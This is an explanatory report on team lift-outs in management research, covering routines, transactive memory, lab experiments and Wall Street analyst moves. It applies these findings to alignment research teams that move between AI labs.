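# Team lift-outs and the transfer of organizational routines: what management research predicts for alignment teams that change labs

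## What a team lift-out is and what a routine is

In a team lift-out, one organization hires an established working group, or most of it, away from another. Management researchers have studied such moves in banking, accounting, law, science and technology, largely to learn whether a group that changes employer can keep its way of working. That includes how its members divide up tasks, check each other's work and decide when something is finished. AI companies now face the same question, since their safety researchers sometimes leave for a competitor in groups.

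### Lift-outs and the moves they resemble

The organization that a team leaves is the source, the one it joins is the host, and the people already working at the host are the incumbents. Groysberg and Abrahams (2006), in *Lift Outs*, studied more than 40 high-profile moves and interviewed team leaders in several industries and countries. They concluded that a lifted-out team makes an impact faster than a newly assembled one because its members already know and trust each other. They also divided a successful move into four stages. First, the host and the team's leader settle whether the move makes sense, while the leader sounds out the rest of the team. The leader then builds ties with the host's top executives, which Groysberg and Abrahams considered the most important factor. Next, the team gets its work running, ideally with clients and suppliers like its old ones. Finally, it wins the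 trust of the incumbents. Much of this list concerns things a team can't bring with it, such as standing with its new bosses. The interviews also record how leaders of prominent moves explain success, and they can't establish how the same people would have done if the host had hired them one at a time.

A single hire arrives without colleagues. In a merger or acquisition, the host gets the whole company, including its contracts, equipment, files and patents, whereas in a lift-out the source keeps all of those and loses only people. In a spin-off, the group forms its own organization and has no incumbents to fit in with. Companies also move teams internally. Nokia transferred skills between its units by moving entire small teams, according to CBS News' *Eight Ways to Build Collaborative Teams* (2007). Those teams kept their employer and presumably many of its systems.

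Comobility is a looser term for two or more colleagues leaving one employer for the same new employer at about the same time. Every lift-out involves comobility, but two colleagues can also end up at the same firm because it is the largest recruiter in town. The difference matters for evidence because a payroll register or patent database can show that two people moved together, but usually not whether anyone recruited them as a team.

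Economists draw a related distinction between firm-specific skill, which is productive only with one employer's systems, people and resources, and colleague-specific skill, which is productive only with particular co-workers and so can move if they move too. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes an unusually fast knee surgeon who works with two dedicated teams in adjoining operating rooms, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years. He says few of the methods he pioneered would be practical without that familiarity. He would keep it at a new hospital only if the nurses came too, and he would still have to persuade the hospital to give him two adjoining rooms.

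### Routines and tacit knowledge

In this report, a routine is a repeated pattern of interdependent action by several people, through which an organization gets a task done. The idea owes most to the economists Nelson and Winter (1982), who objected in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* to the textbook picture of a firm as an optimizer choosing freely among techniques. They proposed that what a firm can do depends mostly on what it already does. Organizations, in their phrase, "remember by doing", which means that a firm holds its operating knowledge in its routines and keeps that knowledge by using it.

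In Nelson and Winter's account, each member of an organization knows how to do certain things and how to recognize the signals that call for them. A signal may be an order, a half-built car arriving on the line, or a remark in the local dialect that every workplace develops. In their crane example, someone on the ground has a hand signal for "down a little more", which is useless unless the crane operator can interpret it and lower the hook accordingly. Each memory is in one person's head, but it works only because the other person has the matching one. Nelson and Winter therefore thought it a mistake to treat an organization's memory as the sum of its members' memories.

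Files and manuals help, but they cannot hold everything, because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holders can use it but cannot fully write it down. The term comes from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summed up the idea as "We know more than we can tell". He gave the example of swimmers, most of whom don't know that they stay afloat by keeping more air in their lungs than usual. Polanyi also watched a new machine for blowing light bulbs in Hungary fail for a year to produce one flawless bulb, while an identical machine ran successfully in Germany. Nelson and Winter point out that tacitness is a matter of degree. Algebra is easier to convey in words than carpentry, and people can put a surprising amount into words when they have to. For example, air traffic controllers have occasionally talked a passenger with no pilot's training through a landing.

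Routines also have a political side. Nelson and Winter describe a working routine as a truce among people whose interests differ. Under its mostly unspoken terms, everyone does the usual amount of work, puts up with the usual amount of criticism, and avoids moves that others might take as an attack. A team that moves together may preserve the truce among its own members, but it has to reach a new one with the host's managers and existing staff.

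Nelson and Winter built this theory for organizations that turn out visibly the same product for years, and they warned that R&D laboratories do not fit it neatly. Later in the book they extended it to research by separating the activity from its results. Nobody can predict what a laboratory will find, but its members can search in a thoroughly habitual way, and that habit counts as a routine.

### One review by three people

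Suppose three researchers at an AI company, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are testing whether a new training method makes a chatbot admit when it does not know an answer. They find a large improvement. They review the result before relying on it, as they do with every surprising result. Ana reads a few hundred of the chatbot's answers. Ben repeats the training from a different random starting point. Chloe works out whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. They meet on Thursday and accept the result if nobody still objects.

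Some of this is individual skill. Ana has read so many answers that she can tell when the chatbot has only learned to sound hesitant, but she could not write a checklist that would let a newcomer do the same. Chloe's knowledge of statistics is also her own, although a good textbook covers most of it. Either woman would take her skill with her to another company.

Other parts exist only between people. When Ana says that an answer "reads oddly", Ben knows from experience that he should stop the rerun and look at the training data. Anyone else would take it for a comment on style. Chloe does not check Ben's code because she knows he tests it twice, and he tests it twice because he knows she does not check it. They also understand, without having discussed it, that Ana may delay a paper for a week but not a month. If Ana leaves alone, she still knows her part in these arrangements, but nobody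 at her new lab knows the other parts.

The rest of the routine stays behind no matter who leaves. The company owns the software that stores the chatbot's answers and the computers Ben uses for reruns. A company rule also gives the group spare computing time for repeating experiments. If a new lab required a manager's approval for every rerun, Ben might start to repeat only the results he already doubts. The three would still meet on Thursdays and would probably still describe their review in the same words.

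Feldman and Pentland (2003), in *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, distinguish between the ostensive and performative aspects of a routine. The ostensive aspect is the pattern as people understand and describe it, such as "we review every surprising result". The performative aspect is what specific people do at a specific time and place, such as holding this Thursday's review meeting without Ben, who is off sick. Feldman and Pentland argue that routines can be a source of flexibility as well as rigidity, because every performance leaves some room to do things differently, and enough small departures can change the pattern.

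The distinction matters for method because a researcher who interviews a team after its move will hear the description and may miss the drift in practice. It also makes it slightly misleading to speak of "carrying" a routine to a new employer. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland, D'Adderio and Lazaric, 2016) treats routines as practices with their own internal dynamics. On that view, a team that moves has to start performing its routine again with whatever the new employer provides.

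### Why a group should lose less than one person

In *Knowledge Transfer*, Argote and Ingram (2000) described an organization's knowledge as held in its members, tools and tasks, and in the links among them, such as who works with whom, which task follows which, and who uses which tool for what. They argued that the links are the hardest part to transfer because they are the least likely to fit a new setting. A division of labour that suits Ana, Ben and Chloe may not suit three other people. They also argued that this can help a firm protect its advantage. People within one firm resemble each other more than people in different firms do, so knowledge that depends on interactions among people spreads more easily inside the firm than to competitors.

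A lift-out gets around that protection because the host hires the people at both ends of a link. A partial lift-out preserves fewer of these links than the number of movers might suggest. A group of ten contains 45 pairs of colleagues. If five of them move, they bring 10 of those pairs (22%), and if eight move, they bring 28 (62%). Pairs are a crude measure, because some colleagues hardly interact and a few links may matter much more than the rest. Still, the count is a reason to think that a partial lift-out could deliver a good deal less than the host would expect from the number of people it hires. The count also leaves out the links between people and the source's tools, which break however many people move.

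Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what, and laboratory and field studies have linked it to better group performance. Argote and Ren (2012), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, use a market research team to show what a person loses by changing teams alone. One member handles sampling and data analysis, another writes questions, and a third runs the survey and deals with the client. When the question writer joins another team, she finds that her new colleagues assumed she would also handle sampling. She is less effective there, even though she writes questions as well as before.

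Argote and Ren argue that routines depend less on particular people than transactive memory does, because a routine specifies steps that anyone suitable can perform. This weakens the case for lift-outs, since the number of people who move should matter a lot for "who knows what" but less for the routine. The claim is hard to reconcile with the crane example, where the routine depends on the linked memories of two particular people. Much probably depends on how much of the routine somebody has written down, because an assembly procedure can survive a complete change of staff but Ana's "reads oddly" cannot.

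Nelson and Winter also doubted that copying a routine requires moving everyone. They argued that when a firm opens a second plant, a few experienced people can supply the core of the routine, and moving each additional person saves less. The firm can also consult the first plant whenever something goes wrong. A competitor trying to imitate the plant from outside cannot, and Nelson and Winter observed that one of its best tactics is to hire the employees whom the owner would have sent to a second plant. A lift-out host is in roughly the competitor's position, because it has people who remember the original routine but cannot go back and observe it. Nelson and Winter came closest to discussing lift-outs in a footnote that asked, without answering, how much would change if a plant passed, as a functioning unit, from one very large corporation to another.

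### Alignment agendas and three meanings of survival

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as intended. Developers train these systems on large amounts of data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line, so a system can acquire tendencies that nobody wanted and that tests may not reveal. An alignment agenda is a sustained research programme with its own problem, methods, tools and standards of evidence. For example, researchers might study how people can supervise a system whose answers they cannot check. They might run trials in which weaker judges grade stronger models, using software and a lot of computing time, and accept a result only after a second group has repeated it. An agenda needs routines like the Thursday review, and it needs someone to keep funding work on its particular problem.

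When people say that a team "survived" a move, they may mean that its members keep performing well. This is the easiest outcome to measure, because rankings, revenues and publications are recorded. Even this outcome is uncertain. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, warned that star recruits tend to perform less well for a new employer. But good performance is little evidence that the team kept its routines. Ana, for example, could do well at a host that reviews experiments in a completely different way.

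Or they may mean that the team reproduces its routine. Showing this requires comparing how the group worked before and after the move. Even a close match doesn't show that the team brought the routine to the host. Levitt and March (1988) list personnel movement as one of several channels through which routines spread, along with education, imitation and professional training. The host's existing staff might have read a paper by Ana, Ben and Chloe and adopted the Thursday review before any of them arrived.

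The research direction can continue or stop regardless of what happens to the team and its routine. Ana, Ben and Chloe might move together and keep their review, but spend the next two years applying it to a coding product because the host lab needs that work. Meanwhile, the source lab might hire three new people to keep studying whether chatbots admit ignorance, with different methods and no Thursday meeting.

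## Laboratory experiments on groups that carry a way of working

In a working company, it is hard to tell whether a routine arrived with the people who moved or in some other way. Laboratory experiments avoid most of this problem because the experimenter creates the routine, records how people perform it, and can randomly assign who works with whom. But the routines are very small, involving playing cards, transistor radios and paper boats, and the people who perform them have usually known each other for only an hour or a week.

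### A card game that produces habits

Cohen and Bacdayan (1994), in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, set out to watch a routine form by having pairs of people repeatedly play a card game, Target the Two. Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment in Italy with 32 pairs, each playing 40 hands.

The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card that the partner can't see. The other four lie on the board, two face down and two face up, with one of the face-up cards in a spot called the target. The pair completes a hand by getting the two of hearts onto the target. Players take turns either swapping the card in their hand for one on the board or passing. One player, the Colorkeeper, may swap with the target only if the two cards have the same colour. The other,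 the Numberkeeper, may do so only if they have the same number. The pair earns a shared reward that is larger if they finish quickly, so neither player gains by obstructing the other.

In one deal that Egidi prints, the Colorkeeper holds the winning card, the two of hearts, but can't play it because the target holds a black card, the three of clubs. One solution takes four moves. The Colorkeeper swaps the two of hearts for the two of clubs, which lies face up on the board, and the Numberkeeper picks up the two of hearts. The Colorkeeper then puts the two of clubs on the target (black for black), and the Numberkeeper replaces it with the two of hearts (a two for a two). The first move makes sense only if the Numberkeeper works out why the Colorkeeper gave up the card they both want. Talking would make this easy. In a later version of the game by Wollersheim and Heimeriks, in *Dynamic Capabilities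 and Their Characteristic Qualities*, the experimenters strongly urged players not to talk during play, so players had to learn such things from what their partners did.

Cohen and Bacdayan looked for four signs that a pair had developed a routine. A pair with a routine should complete hands more reliably, play faster and repeat the same sequences of moves. It should also sometimes play worse than it could, because it applies its usual sequence to a deal where another would work better. If the Numberkeeper in the deal above already held the three of hearts, the pair could finish in three moves: the Colorkeeper passes, the Numberkeeper puts the three of hearts on the target, and the Colorkeeper replaces it with the two of hearts. A pair in the habit of giving the winning card away would take four.

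The pairs did develop interlocking patterns of this kind. Cohen and Bacdayan also had some players exchange roles and aim for the two of clubs instead of the two of hearts. The logic of the game stayed the same, so a player who understood it as a set of facts could in principle have adapted. Cohen and Bacdayan argued that players instead store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, which is memory for how to do things. Procedural memory is fairly automatic and hard to put into words, unlike declarative memory, which holds facts and events. Psychologists have found that skills stored this way transfer only to a narrow range of new situations. If routines consist of such skills, spread over several people, that would explain both why they run so smoothly and why people keep using them where they don't fit.

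A change of rules seems to hurt some pairs much more than others. Wollersheim and Heimeriks made the same change without warning for 84 pairs, and the pairs that earned more afterwards had also lost less from the switch. Even some of the lower earners made more money than before.

Egidi's view of what players remember is somewhat different. The game has several hundred possible deals, too many for anyone to memorize a sequence for each. He concluded that each player learns a small set of personal rules, such as "if the board looks like this, or my partner does that, then do this". The routine emerges from the interaction of the two players' rules, and neither player has to know all of it. Egidi noted that his design could not show whether players were aware of their rules, so it could not establish that the rules were tacit. For a lift-out, his account suggests that a person who moves alone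 takes only one of the two sets of rules, and that some of those rules would be triggered only by the old partner's behaviour. Two people who move together take both sets, but many of their rules also depend on the state of the board, which in a lift-out corresponds to the working conditions at the host.

Wollersheim and Heimeriks then merged their pairs into 42 groups of four, which played a larger version of the game with two extra cards. They matched pairs that had coped well with the rule change with each other, and did the same with pairs that had coped badly. The groups that had coped well earned more, used more suitable sequences of moves and became more efficient at coordinating. This is one of the few experiments in which people join a new group with a partner and a shared habit. But they sorted the pairs by earlier earnings rather than at random, so the result may show little more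 than that people who were good at the card game remained good at it. The experiment also had no groups of four strangers, so we can't tell from it whether arriving as a pair helped.

### Radios, and knowing who knows what

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995), in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, came closer to the question behind a lift-out by comparing groups that had learned a job together with groups whose members had learned it alone. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either in groups or alone. A week later, everyone tried to recall the procedure and built a radio in a group of three. People trained in a group kept the same partners, while those trained alone joined new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios.

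Liang and colleagues attributed this mainly to transactive memory, the shared knowledge of who knows what, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner first analysed in couples. To look for it in the radio groups, raters watched videotapes and judged how far members specialized in different parts of the assembly, how smoothly they worked together, and how much they trusted each other's knowledge of radios.

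People who train together may also like each other more or be more at ease in a group, and either could produce better radios without transactive memory. Moreland and his colleagues ran follow-up experiments to test these explanations. To see whether cohesion explained the benefit, they had some people train alone but do a team-building exercise with their future partners. They also had people train in groups and then work in different ones, to see whether general practice at group work was enough. Only the groups that had trained together and stayed together did better, and the rest performed about as well as people who had trained alone. Lewis and Herndon (2011) list these follow-ups among many later studies that link transactive memory to performance.

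The reshuffled groups are about the closest laboratory equivalent to a host that hires three experienced people from three different teams. Every member could build a radio and had already built one in a group, but the advantage disappeared when their partners changed, so it was what economists call colleague-specific.

A further experiment by Moreland and Myaskovsky complicates the case for hiring whole teams. They trained people alone but gave some of them written information about what each of their new partners was good at. Those groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, which suggests that much of the benefit came from knowing each other's skills, and that people can learn this without working side by side. A host could therefore get some of the benefit of a lift-out by telling new colleagues about each other's strengths. This may not extend far beyond assembling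 radios. It is easy to write down who is good at wiring, but it would be much harder to write a note that taught a stranger what Ana means by "reads oddly".

Another open question is whether transactive memory helps when the task changes, as often happens when a team changes employer. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* reports an experiment in which groups were more likely to grasp the general principles of a field if they already had a transactive memory and had worked on two tasks in that field. This is encouraging for a research team whose new employer gives it a problem close to its old one, but less so for a team that has to drop its subject and work on a product.

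### One newcomer with a better way to fold a boat

*Knowledge Transfer Between Groups via Personnel Rotation* (Kane, Argote and Levine, 2005) studied a situation that did not arise in the radio experiments, in which a newcomer has to win over a group that already does things differently. Groups learned to make paper boats on a small assembly line, some with seven folds and others with twelve. The seven-fold method was much more efficient overall, but it included a tricky fold that the person in the middle of the line had to make. Each session had two groups, and their middle members swapped places partway through. A group could therefore receive someone who knew its own method, a better one or a worse one.

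The experimenters also varied whether the two groups had a shared identity, meaning they saw themselves as parts of one larger group. In some sessions the groups had the same name, sat mixed together and earned rewards that depended on how both performed. In others they had different names, sat separately and earned rewards independently.

Almost no group adopted a worse method from a newcomer. Groups adopted a better one about 70% of the time if they shared an identity with the newcomer and about 25% of the time otherwise, according to *Describe Kane et al (2005) and maybe Levine & Choi (2009)* (2014), a summary on a social science blog. So without a shared identity, roughly three in four groups kept using twelve folds even though the newcomer in their line knew how to do it in seven.

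On her research page, *Knowledge transfer*, Kane interprets this work to mean that a shared identity makes people consider a newcomer's method carefully. She contrasts this with an older view in psychology that people blindly adopt the opinions of their own group. Groups almost always rejected the worse method, which supports her interpretation, because blind loyalty would have led them to accept that method too.

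The effect on output was weaker than the effect on adoption. All groups made more boats over time. In groups with a shared identity, output rose more when the newcomer brought a better method than when they brought a worse one, but the difference was small, probably because learning a new method takes time away from making boats. Groups without a shared identity showed no difference, as one would expect if they rarely changed their method. A host that judged a new routine after its first few weeks might also see little gain and conclude too early that the routine was no improvement.

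The design can't distinguish newcomers who kept quiet from groups that refused to listen, and these problems call for different remedies. The shared-identity condition also combined a common name and mixed seating with joint pay. Some of the effect may therefore come from money, since people who profit from another group's success have a good reason to exchange methods with it, whether or not they feel they belong to the same group.

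Kane (2010), in *Unlocking Knowledge Transfer Potential*, used a similar set-up and found that the effect of a shared identity depended on how easily people could see a method's merits. When the merits were hidden, groups were more likely to adopt a routine if they shared an identity with the newcomer. This is bad news for a research team, because the value of a careful review lies mostly in the mistaken conclusions that a lab avoids, which can't be counted as paper boats can. If Kane's result carries over, whether the host's staff accept something like the Thursday review should depend heavily on whether they regard Ana, Ben and Chloe as part of their own group.

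Newer experiments also suggest caution about single newcomers. Phlegar, del Rosario, Dumitru and West (2026) asked 370 teams of three to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. According to the news site Silicon Canals, everyone read the same notes on the applicants, but one person also had information that the team needed to choose correctly. When that person was an original member, 28.7% of teams chose the right applicant, compared with 15% when that person was a newcomer who arrived after the others had spent five minutes together. Random choice would have been right 25% of the time, so the teams with an informed newcomer did worse than chance, presumably because the shared notes favoured another applicant.

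Fahrenkopf, Guo and Argote studied how a newcomer's earlier experience affects their work in a new group. According to Aarhus BSS's *Practical experience is important in a job*, they divided 309 people into groups of three. Of these groups, 62 received a new member and 41 supplied one. They expected specialists to be less useful to a new group than generalists, because a specialist's work depends more on the people doing the other parts. They confirmed that newcomers' earlier practical experience affects how well they can apply what they know, even when their formal training is the same. Researchers on large AI projects are often specialists, which would strengthen the case for hiring them with colleagues whose work fits theirs.

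### What changes if the newcomers are a team

The participants in these experiments, mostly students, spent a few hours on a task they would never do again, so the results could understate or overstate how much real groups resist newcomers' methods. Those who folded paper boats had known their method for less than a day, whereas real incumbents may have built careers on theirs and could resist much harder. But a newcomer in a laboratory has no reputation, while a well-known team may arrive with a public record and a senior manager's support. Groups that have been performing badly are also more willing to learn from newcomers, and an organization that hires a whole team may well be dissatisfied with its own work.

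A bigger difference between the experiment and a lift-out is that Kane, Argote and Levine moved one person at a time. A lone newcomer to their assembly line could not use the seven-fold method unless the others agreed to it. Three people who moved together could have formed their own line and kept using the method without anyone else's agreement. For a lift-out, the 25% figure is therefore better read as a warning that the routine may not spread to the rest of the host than as an estimate of whether the team will keep it. The team would still depend on outsiders wherever its work needed their data, computers or approval.

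Adding more newcomers doesn't necessarily make a group work better either. McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can’t Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, had groups of four play a game that rewarded coordination, then replaced two members of each group. Trust and performance both fell. Information about the newcomers' past performance reduced the damage, but only if the newcomers had the same information about the existing members. Because newcomers made up half of each new group, being outnumbered can't explain the loss of trust. But the newcomers joined individually, so the experiment doesn't show what an established pair would have done.

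A team that arrives together also tends to recreate the conditions under which groups in the boat experiment rejected newcomers' methods. It has its own name and probably its own corner of the office, and the host may have promised it a separate budget or bonus. Rink and Kane (2015), in *How newcomers influence group utilization of their knowledge*, proposed that groups respond better to newcomers who say "we" in a way that includes their new colleagues. Members of a lifted-out team already say "we", usually to mean each other. The host could instead recreate the conditions under which groups accepted newcomers' methods, by seating the team among its existing staff and tying everyone's rewards together. That should help the team's methods spread, but it may weaken the partnership the host hired them for if Ana, Ben and Chloe end up spending most of their time working with other people.

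## Star analysts on Wall Street, 1988 to 1996

A magazine ranked the best Wall Street analysts every year, before and after they changed jobs. The rankings provide a much longer record than a laboratory experiment, but with much less control, because nobody assigned analysts to employers at random. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and several co-authors used them to study how much of a star's performance depends on the person and how much on the employer. They found that analysts who moved with teammates showed no significant decline in performance, which is an obvious argument for lift-outs.

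### Why analysts looked like free agents

A stock analyst at an investment bank follows the companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings and recommends which shares to buy or sell. Analysts write mainly for institutional investors, such as pension funds. Each year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks money managers at these institutions which analysts have helped them most in the past year. The managers score analysts on earnings estimates, stock selection, industry knowledge, written reports, service quality, accessibility and responsiveness. The magazine gives more weight to scores from larger institutions and lists the top four analysts in each industry.

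Groysberg and colleagues counted anyone who made this list between 1988 and 1996 as a star. This gave them 1,052 analysts at 78 banks, of whom 798 covered shares and 254 covered bonds and similar investments. Many appeared in several years, so the data contained 4,200 combinations of analyst and year. They compared the lists with each analyst's employer to see what happened to analysts' ranks after a move. They also spent 167 hours interviewing 86 analysts and supervisors at 24 of the banks. Their 2004 article, written for managers, gives the results in round figures. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) reports the research for an academic audience.

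Analysts seemed to depend on their employers less than most professionals do. Of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the bank. Analysts who changed banks usually lived in the New York area, so they didn't have to relocate, and they kept covering the same industry for the same clients, who consulted an average of 24 reports per industry before making a decision. If an analyst's rank fell after a move, the change of employer was therefore the most likely cause. Groysberg and Nanda (2004), in an early version of *Can They Take it With Them?*, argued that if even analysts have skills specific to one employer, many other professionals probably do too.

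If analysts lose something by moving, people who rely more on an employer's equipment should lose more. But if moving with a few teammates can protect an analyst, it doesn't follow that it would protect a chemist who also loses a laboratory.

### How far the stars fell

In the first year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not returned to its old level five years later. Paul Mlotok, who covered international oil companies, ranked first in his industry at Salomon Brothers in 1988 and third at Morgan Stanley the next year.

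These figures are less dramatic than they sound. The 46% who did poorly were a minority, and Mlotok's clients still ranked him among the four best analysts in his field. The article doesn't explain how it turned ranks into a percentage, so the 20% is best treated as a rough estimate.

Some fall after a move is also likely from chance alone. Analysts reach the top through skill and some luck, and the luck tends not to last, so any top-ranked group will slip on average even if nobody changes jobs. Groysberg and colleagues dealt with much of this by comparing movers with stars who stayed. It is harder to rule out that analysts get their best offers just when they have had an unusually lucky year, in which case movers would slip further than stayers wherever they went. Groysberg and colleagues thought shareholders assumed something similar, that most stars leave near their peak.

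How much a star's performance fell after a move depended heavily on whether the new bank was stronger or weaker than the old one. Groysberg and colleagues separated the six biggest banks, which had the most resources, from the other 72. A quarter of the moves were from a big bank to a smaller one, and these analysts' performance fell the most. Another 57% were between banks with similar capabilities. Those analysts did worse for two years, but from the third year they did as well as stars who had not moved. The remaining 18% moved from smaller banks to big ones, and often their performance didn't fall. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found the same pattern, with no significant decline among analysts who moved to stronger banks.

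If most analysts who switched banks either recovered or never declined, the lasting part of the average decline must come largely from the minority who went to weaker banks. Groysberg and colleagues' description of the stars' decline as "more or less permanent" fits only some kinds of move.

One analyst who left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank said he spent three days getting information from a company, a task his old assistant could have done in under an hour. He then tried to fill a spreadsheet with industry data that had been readily available at Merrill, and found that his new bank had none.

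How much an analyst's performance declined after a move also depended on which bank they left. According to Anand's review (2012) of *Chasing Stars*, Groysberg's 2010 book on this research, analysts from Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Brothers declined least, and those from Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs declined most. Groysberg argued that this was because Merrill and Goldman invested more in training and firm-specific ways of working. He divided the obstacles to portability into hard ones, such as proprietary computer systems, and soft ones, such as Goldman's many interconnected practices and procedures. The soft obstacles are close to what this report calls routines. A team that moves together might bring some of them along, but it would have to leave the computer systems behind.

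### Analysts who brought their teams

Some stars moved with a group of other analysts, salespeople and traders. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found that stars who moved with teammates had "no significant decline in short-term or long-term performance", while the decline was especially pronounced among those who moved alone.

"No significant decline" means that the average change was statistically indistinguishable from zero, not that it was zero or even small. Anand made a considerably stronger claim when he wrote that analysts who left with their teams "experienced almost no decline".

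Whether a fall is statistically significant depends partly on the number of moves, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true average fall is 20% for people who move alone and 10% for people who bring a team, with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points in each group. If 400 people move alone, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in their average, is 50 divided by the square root of 400, or 2.5 points. A 20% fall is eight times that, so it is clearly significant. If only 50 people bring a team, the standard error is about 7 points, and a 10% fall is only 1.4 times that. Researchers usually want a ratio of about two, so they would correctly report no significant decline, even though the average fall for team movers was half that for people who moved alone. With 200 team moves, the same 10% fall would be significant.

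The difference between the two groups in this example, 10 points with a standard error of about 7.5, would not be significant either. So the same data could show a clear decline for solo movers and no significant decline for team movers, yet leave open whether bringing a team helped. Comparing the two groups directly would be more informative than testing each one separately.

The 2004 article doesn't give the number of team moves or a margin of error for the team movers. Anand reports only that Groysberg found team moves to be "not uncommon". Without the count, the result could mean that moving as a team fully protected performance, or that performance fell by too little for the sample to detect.

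The long-term result also needs care because most of the stars had left the bank that hired them within five years. About 36% left in the first three years and another 29% in the following two. The article doesn't report how many of the team movers were still with their teammates by then, so an analyst's good rank in the fifth year could reflect a third employer and entirely different colleagues.

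Groysberg also studied executives who left General Electric (GE) to lead other companies. *Hiring Teams as the Talent* (McKinney, 2006) relays the main result from the management scholar Bob Sutton. Executives who brought in three or more former GE colleagues had annualized abnormal returns of 15.7%, meaning that their companies' shares beat the expected return by that much per year. Those who hired one or none had abnormal returns of −16.7%. A few familiar colleagues could not plausibly account for the whole gap of 32 percentage points. They may have improved the results, but good prospects may also have made them easier to hire. A company whose shares are rising can afford to hire more people, and talented managers are more willing to join a boss who seems likely to succeed.

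### Hires for new businesses and for existing ones

The reason a bank hired a star analyst affected how well the analyst performed there. *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues* (Groysberg and Lee, 2009) distinguishes exploration hires, who start an activity new to the bank, from exploitation hires, who strengthen an existing one. The performance of exploration hires declined in both the short and the long term, while that of exploitation hires declined only in the short term.

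Colleagues from the old bank helped exploration hires preserve some of their performance. This makes sense because a bank entering a new field has few people who can support the star. If a bank has never covered airlines, a newly hired airline analyst will find no junior analyst who knows the industry and no salesperson who knows which clients care about it. People from the old bank can fill those jobs. The word "some" suggests that moving with colleagues reduced the loss without removing it, at least for exploration hires, which is another reason to doubt that "no significant decline" means no decline.

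According to the 2004 article, banks hired 37% of the stars to enter new businesses, 17% to strengthen existing research teams, 26% to replace stars who had left, and 20% to fill posts that less prominent analysts had vacated. The replacements' performance did not decline. Groysberg and colleagues thought this was because they stepped into a gap and learned to use the resources around it. Performance fell most among analysts who started new businesses, who had little to build on, and those who joined existing teams, who had to struggle against the people already there.

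This is hard to reconcile with the finding that exploitation hires suffered only a short-term drop, since strengthening an existing team clearly counts as exploitation. The later paper's exploitation hires may have included the replacements, who did well and would have raised the average. The distinction between replacements and other hires matters for lift-outs because a whole team seldom fits a single vacancy. Unless the host has just lost a team of its own, the newcomers will probably either start something new or work next to people who already do something similar, the two positions in which individual stars did worst.

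Groysberg and colleagues found that resentment of a new star could damage the existing group for years. Senior managers often gave the newcomer more resources than a long-serving colleague who had performed equally well. The head of research at one bank compared hiring a star to an organ transplant in which the new organ takes too much of the blood supply. In later research on analysts, summarized by IESE Insight, Prato and Ferraro argue that a star's arrival can take resources from lower-status colleagues and worsen their performance. A lifted-out team needs more desks, pay and attention than a single star, so the problem could easily be greater. But a team that brings its own assistants and salespeople may take up less of the incumbents' time.

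Investors were sceptical of all these hires. When a bank announced that it had hired a star, its shares fell by an average of 0.74%, or about $24 million. Groysberg and Lee found a stronger reaction to exploration hires. Groysberg and Nanda found that investors saw losing a star as neither good nor bad for a bank. These reactions fit better with a belief that hiring banks paid too much than with a belief that valuable skills were moving between banks. If investors had thought skills were moving, the losing bank's shares should have fallen and the hiring bank's risen.

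### Two groups from Drexel

The investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in February 1990, leaving many experienced people in need of jobs. Arthur Kirsch, who had run its equity business, picked 70 of them and took them to County NatWest Securities, the American securities arm of Britain's National Westminster Bank. The parent bank wanted to grow in the United States, and Kirsch offered it a ready-made group with an experienced leader. Most of the stars left in less than two years because they could not rebuild their franchises. Kirsch resigned in December 1992, and County NatWest gave up trying to become a major Wall Street firm.

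Barclays de Zoete Wedd (BZW), the investment banking arm of Barclays, hired 40 star analysts and salespeople from Drexel in the same year. The operation lost money. Within a year, BZW asked Howard Coates, the head of its equities division, to step down. His successor, Jonathan Davie, stopped the hiring and asked many of the expensive recruits to leave.

Both banks were weak in the business they were trying to build, so these were large-scale exploration hires. The newcomers had many former colleagues around them, but they no longer had Drexel's systems or its standing with American clients. In that respect the cases fit the rest of the research, which finds that colleagues can replace some of what a star loses, but not the resources of a strong bank.

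Neither case is a clean test of moving an intact team. Kirsch chose 70 people out of a larger business, and selecting the best individuals may leave out the people who made them effective. Conditions were also poor, since the American economy went into recession in the summer of 1990. Hiring people one by one could fail just as badly. Prudential Securities hired 30 senior bankers and 12 star analysts in five months in 1987, offering them high pay that didn't depend on performance. It soon ran up losses, probably made worse by the stock market crash that October, and fired a quarter of the stars.

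Hiring from failed rivals had mixed results after the failures of Drexel and the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off*. Groysberg and colleagues chose County NatWest and BZW to illustrate what can go wrong, so the two cases don't show how often group moves fail.

A lift-out can fail for the host without harming the people who moved, because rankings belong to the analyst and not the bank. A star who joined County NatWest with her team, left after 18 months and kept her place in the rankings at a third bank would look like a successful mover in the ranking data, even though hiring her would have been a costly mistake for County NatWest. The finding about team movers is therefore much more about the stars' careers than about the host's return on its money.

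### Access to the top, and the four stages

Groysberg and Abrahams described four stages that can help hosts avoid such failures, from the first talks with the team's leader to winning the trust of existing staff. They held that the stages come in the same order in every successful lift-out, whatever the industry, country or size of team, and that each depends on the others. In the first stage, for example, the host and the team should agree on business goals as well as on whether the team will come. If they leave the goals until later, the host may discover that the team expected to keep its old clients while the host wanted it to find new ones.

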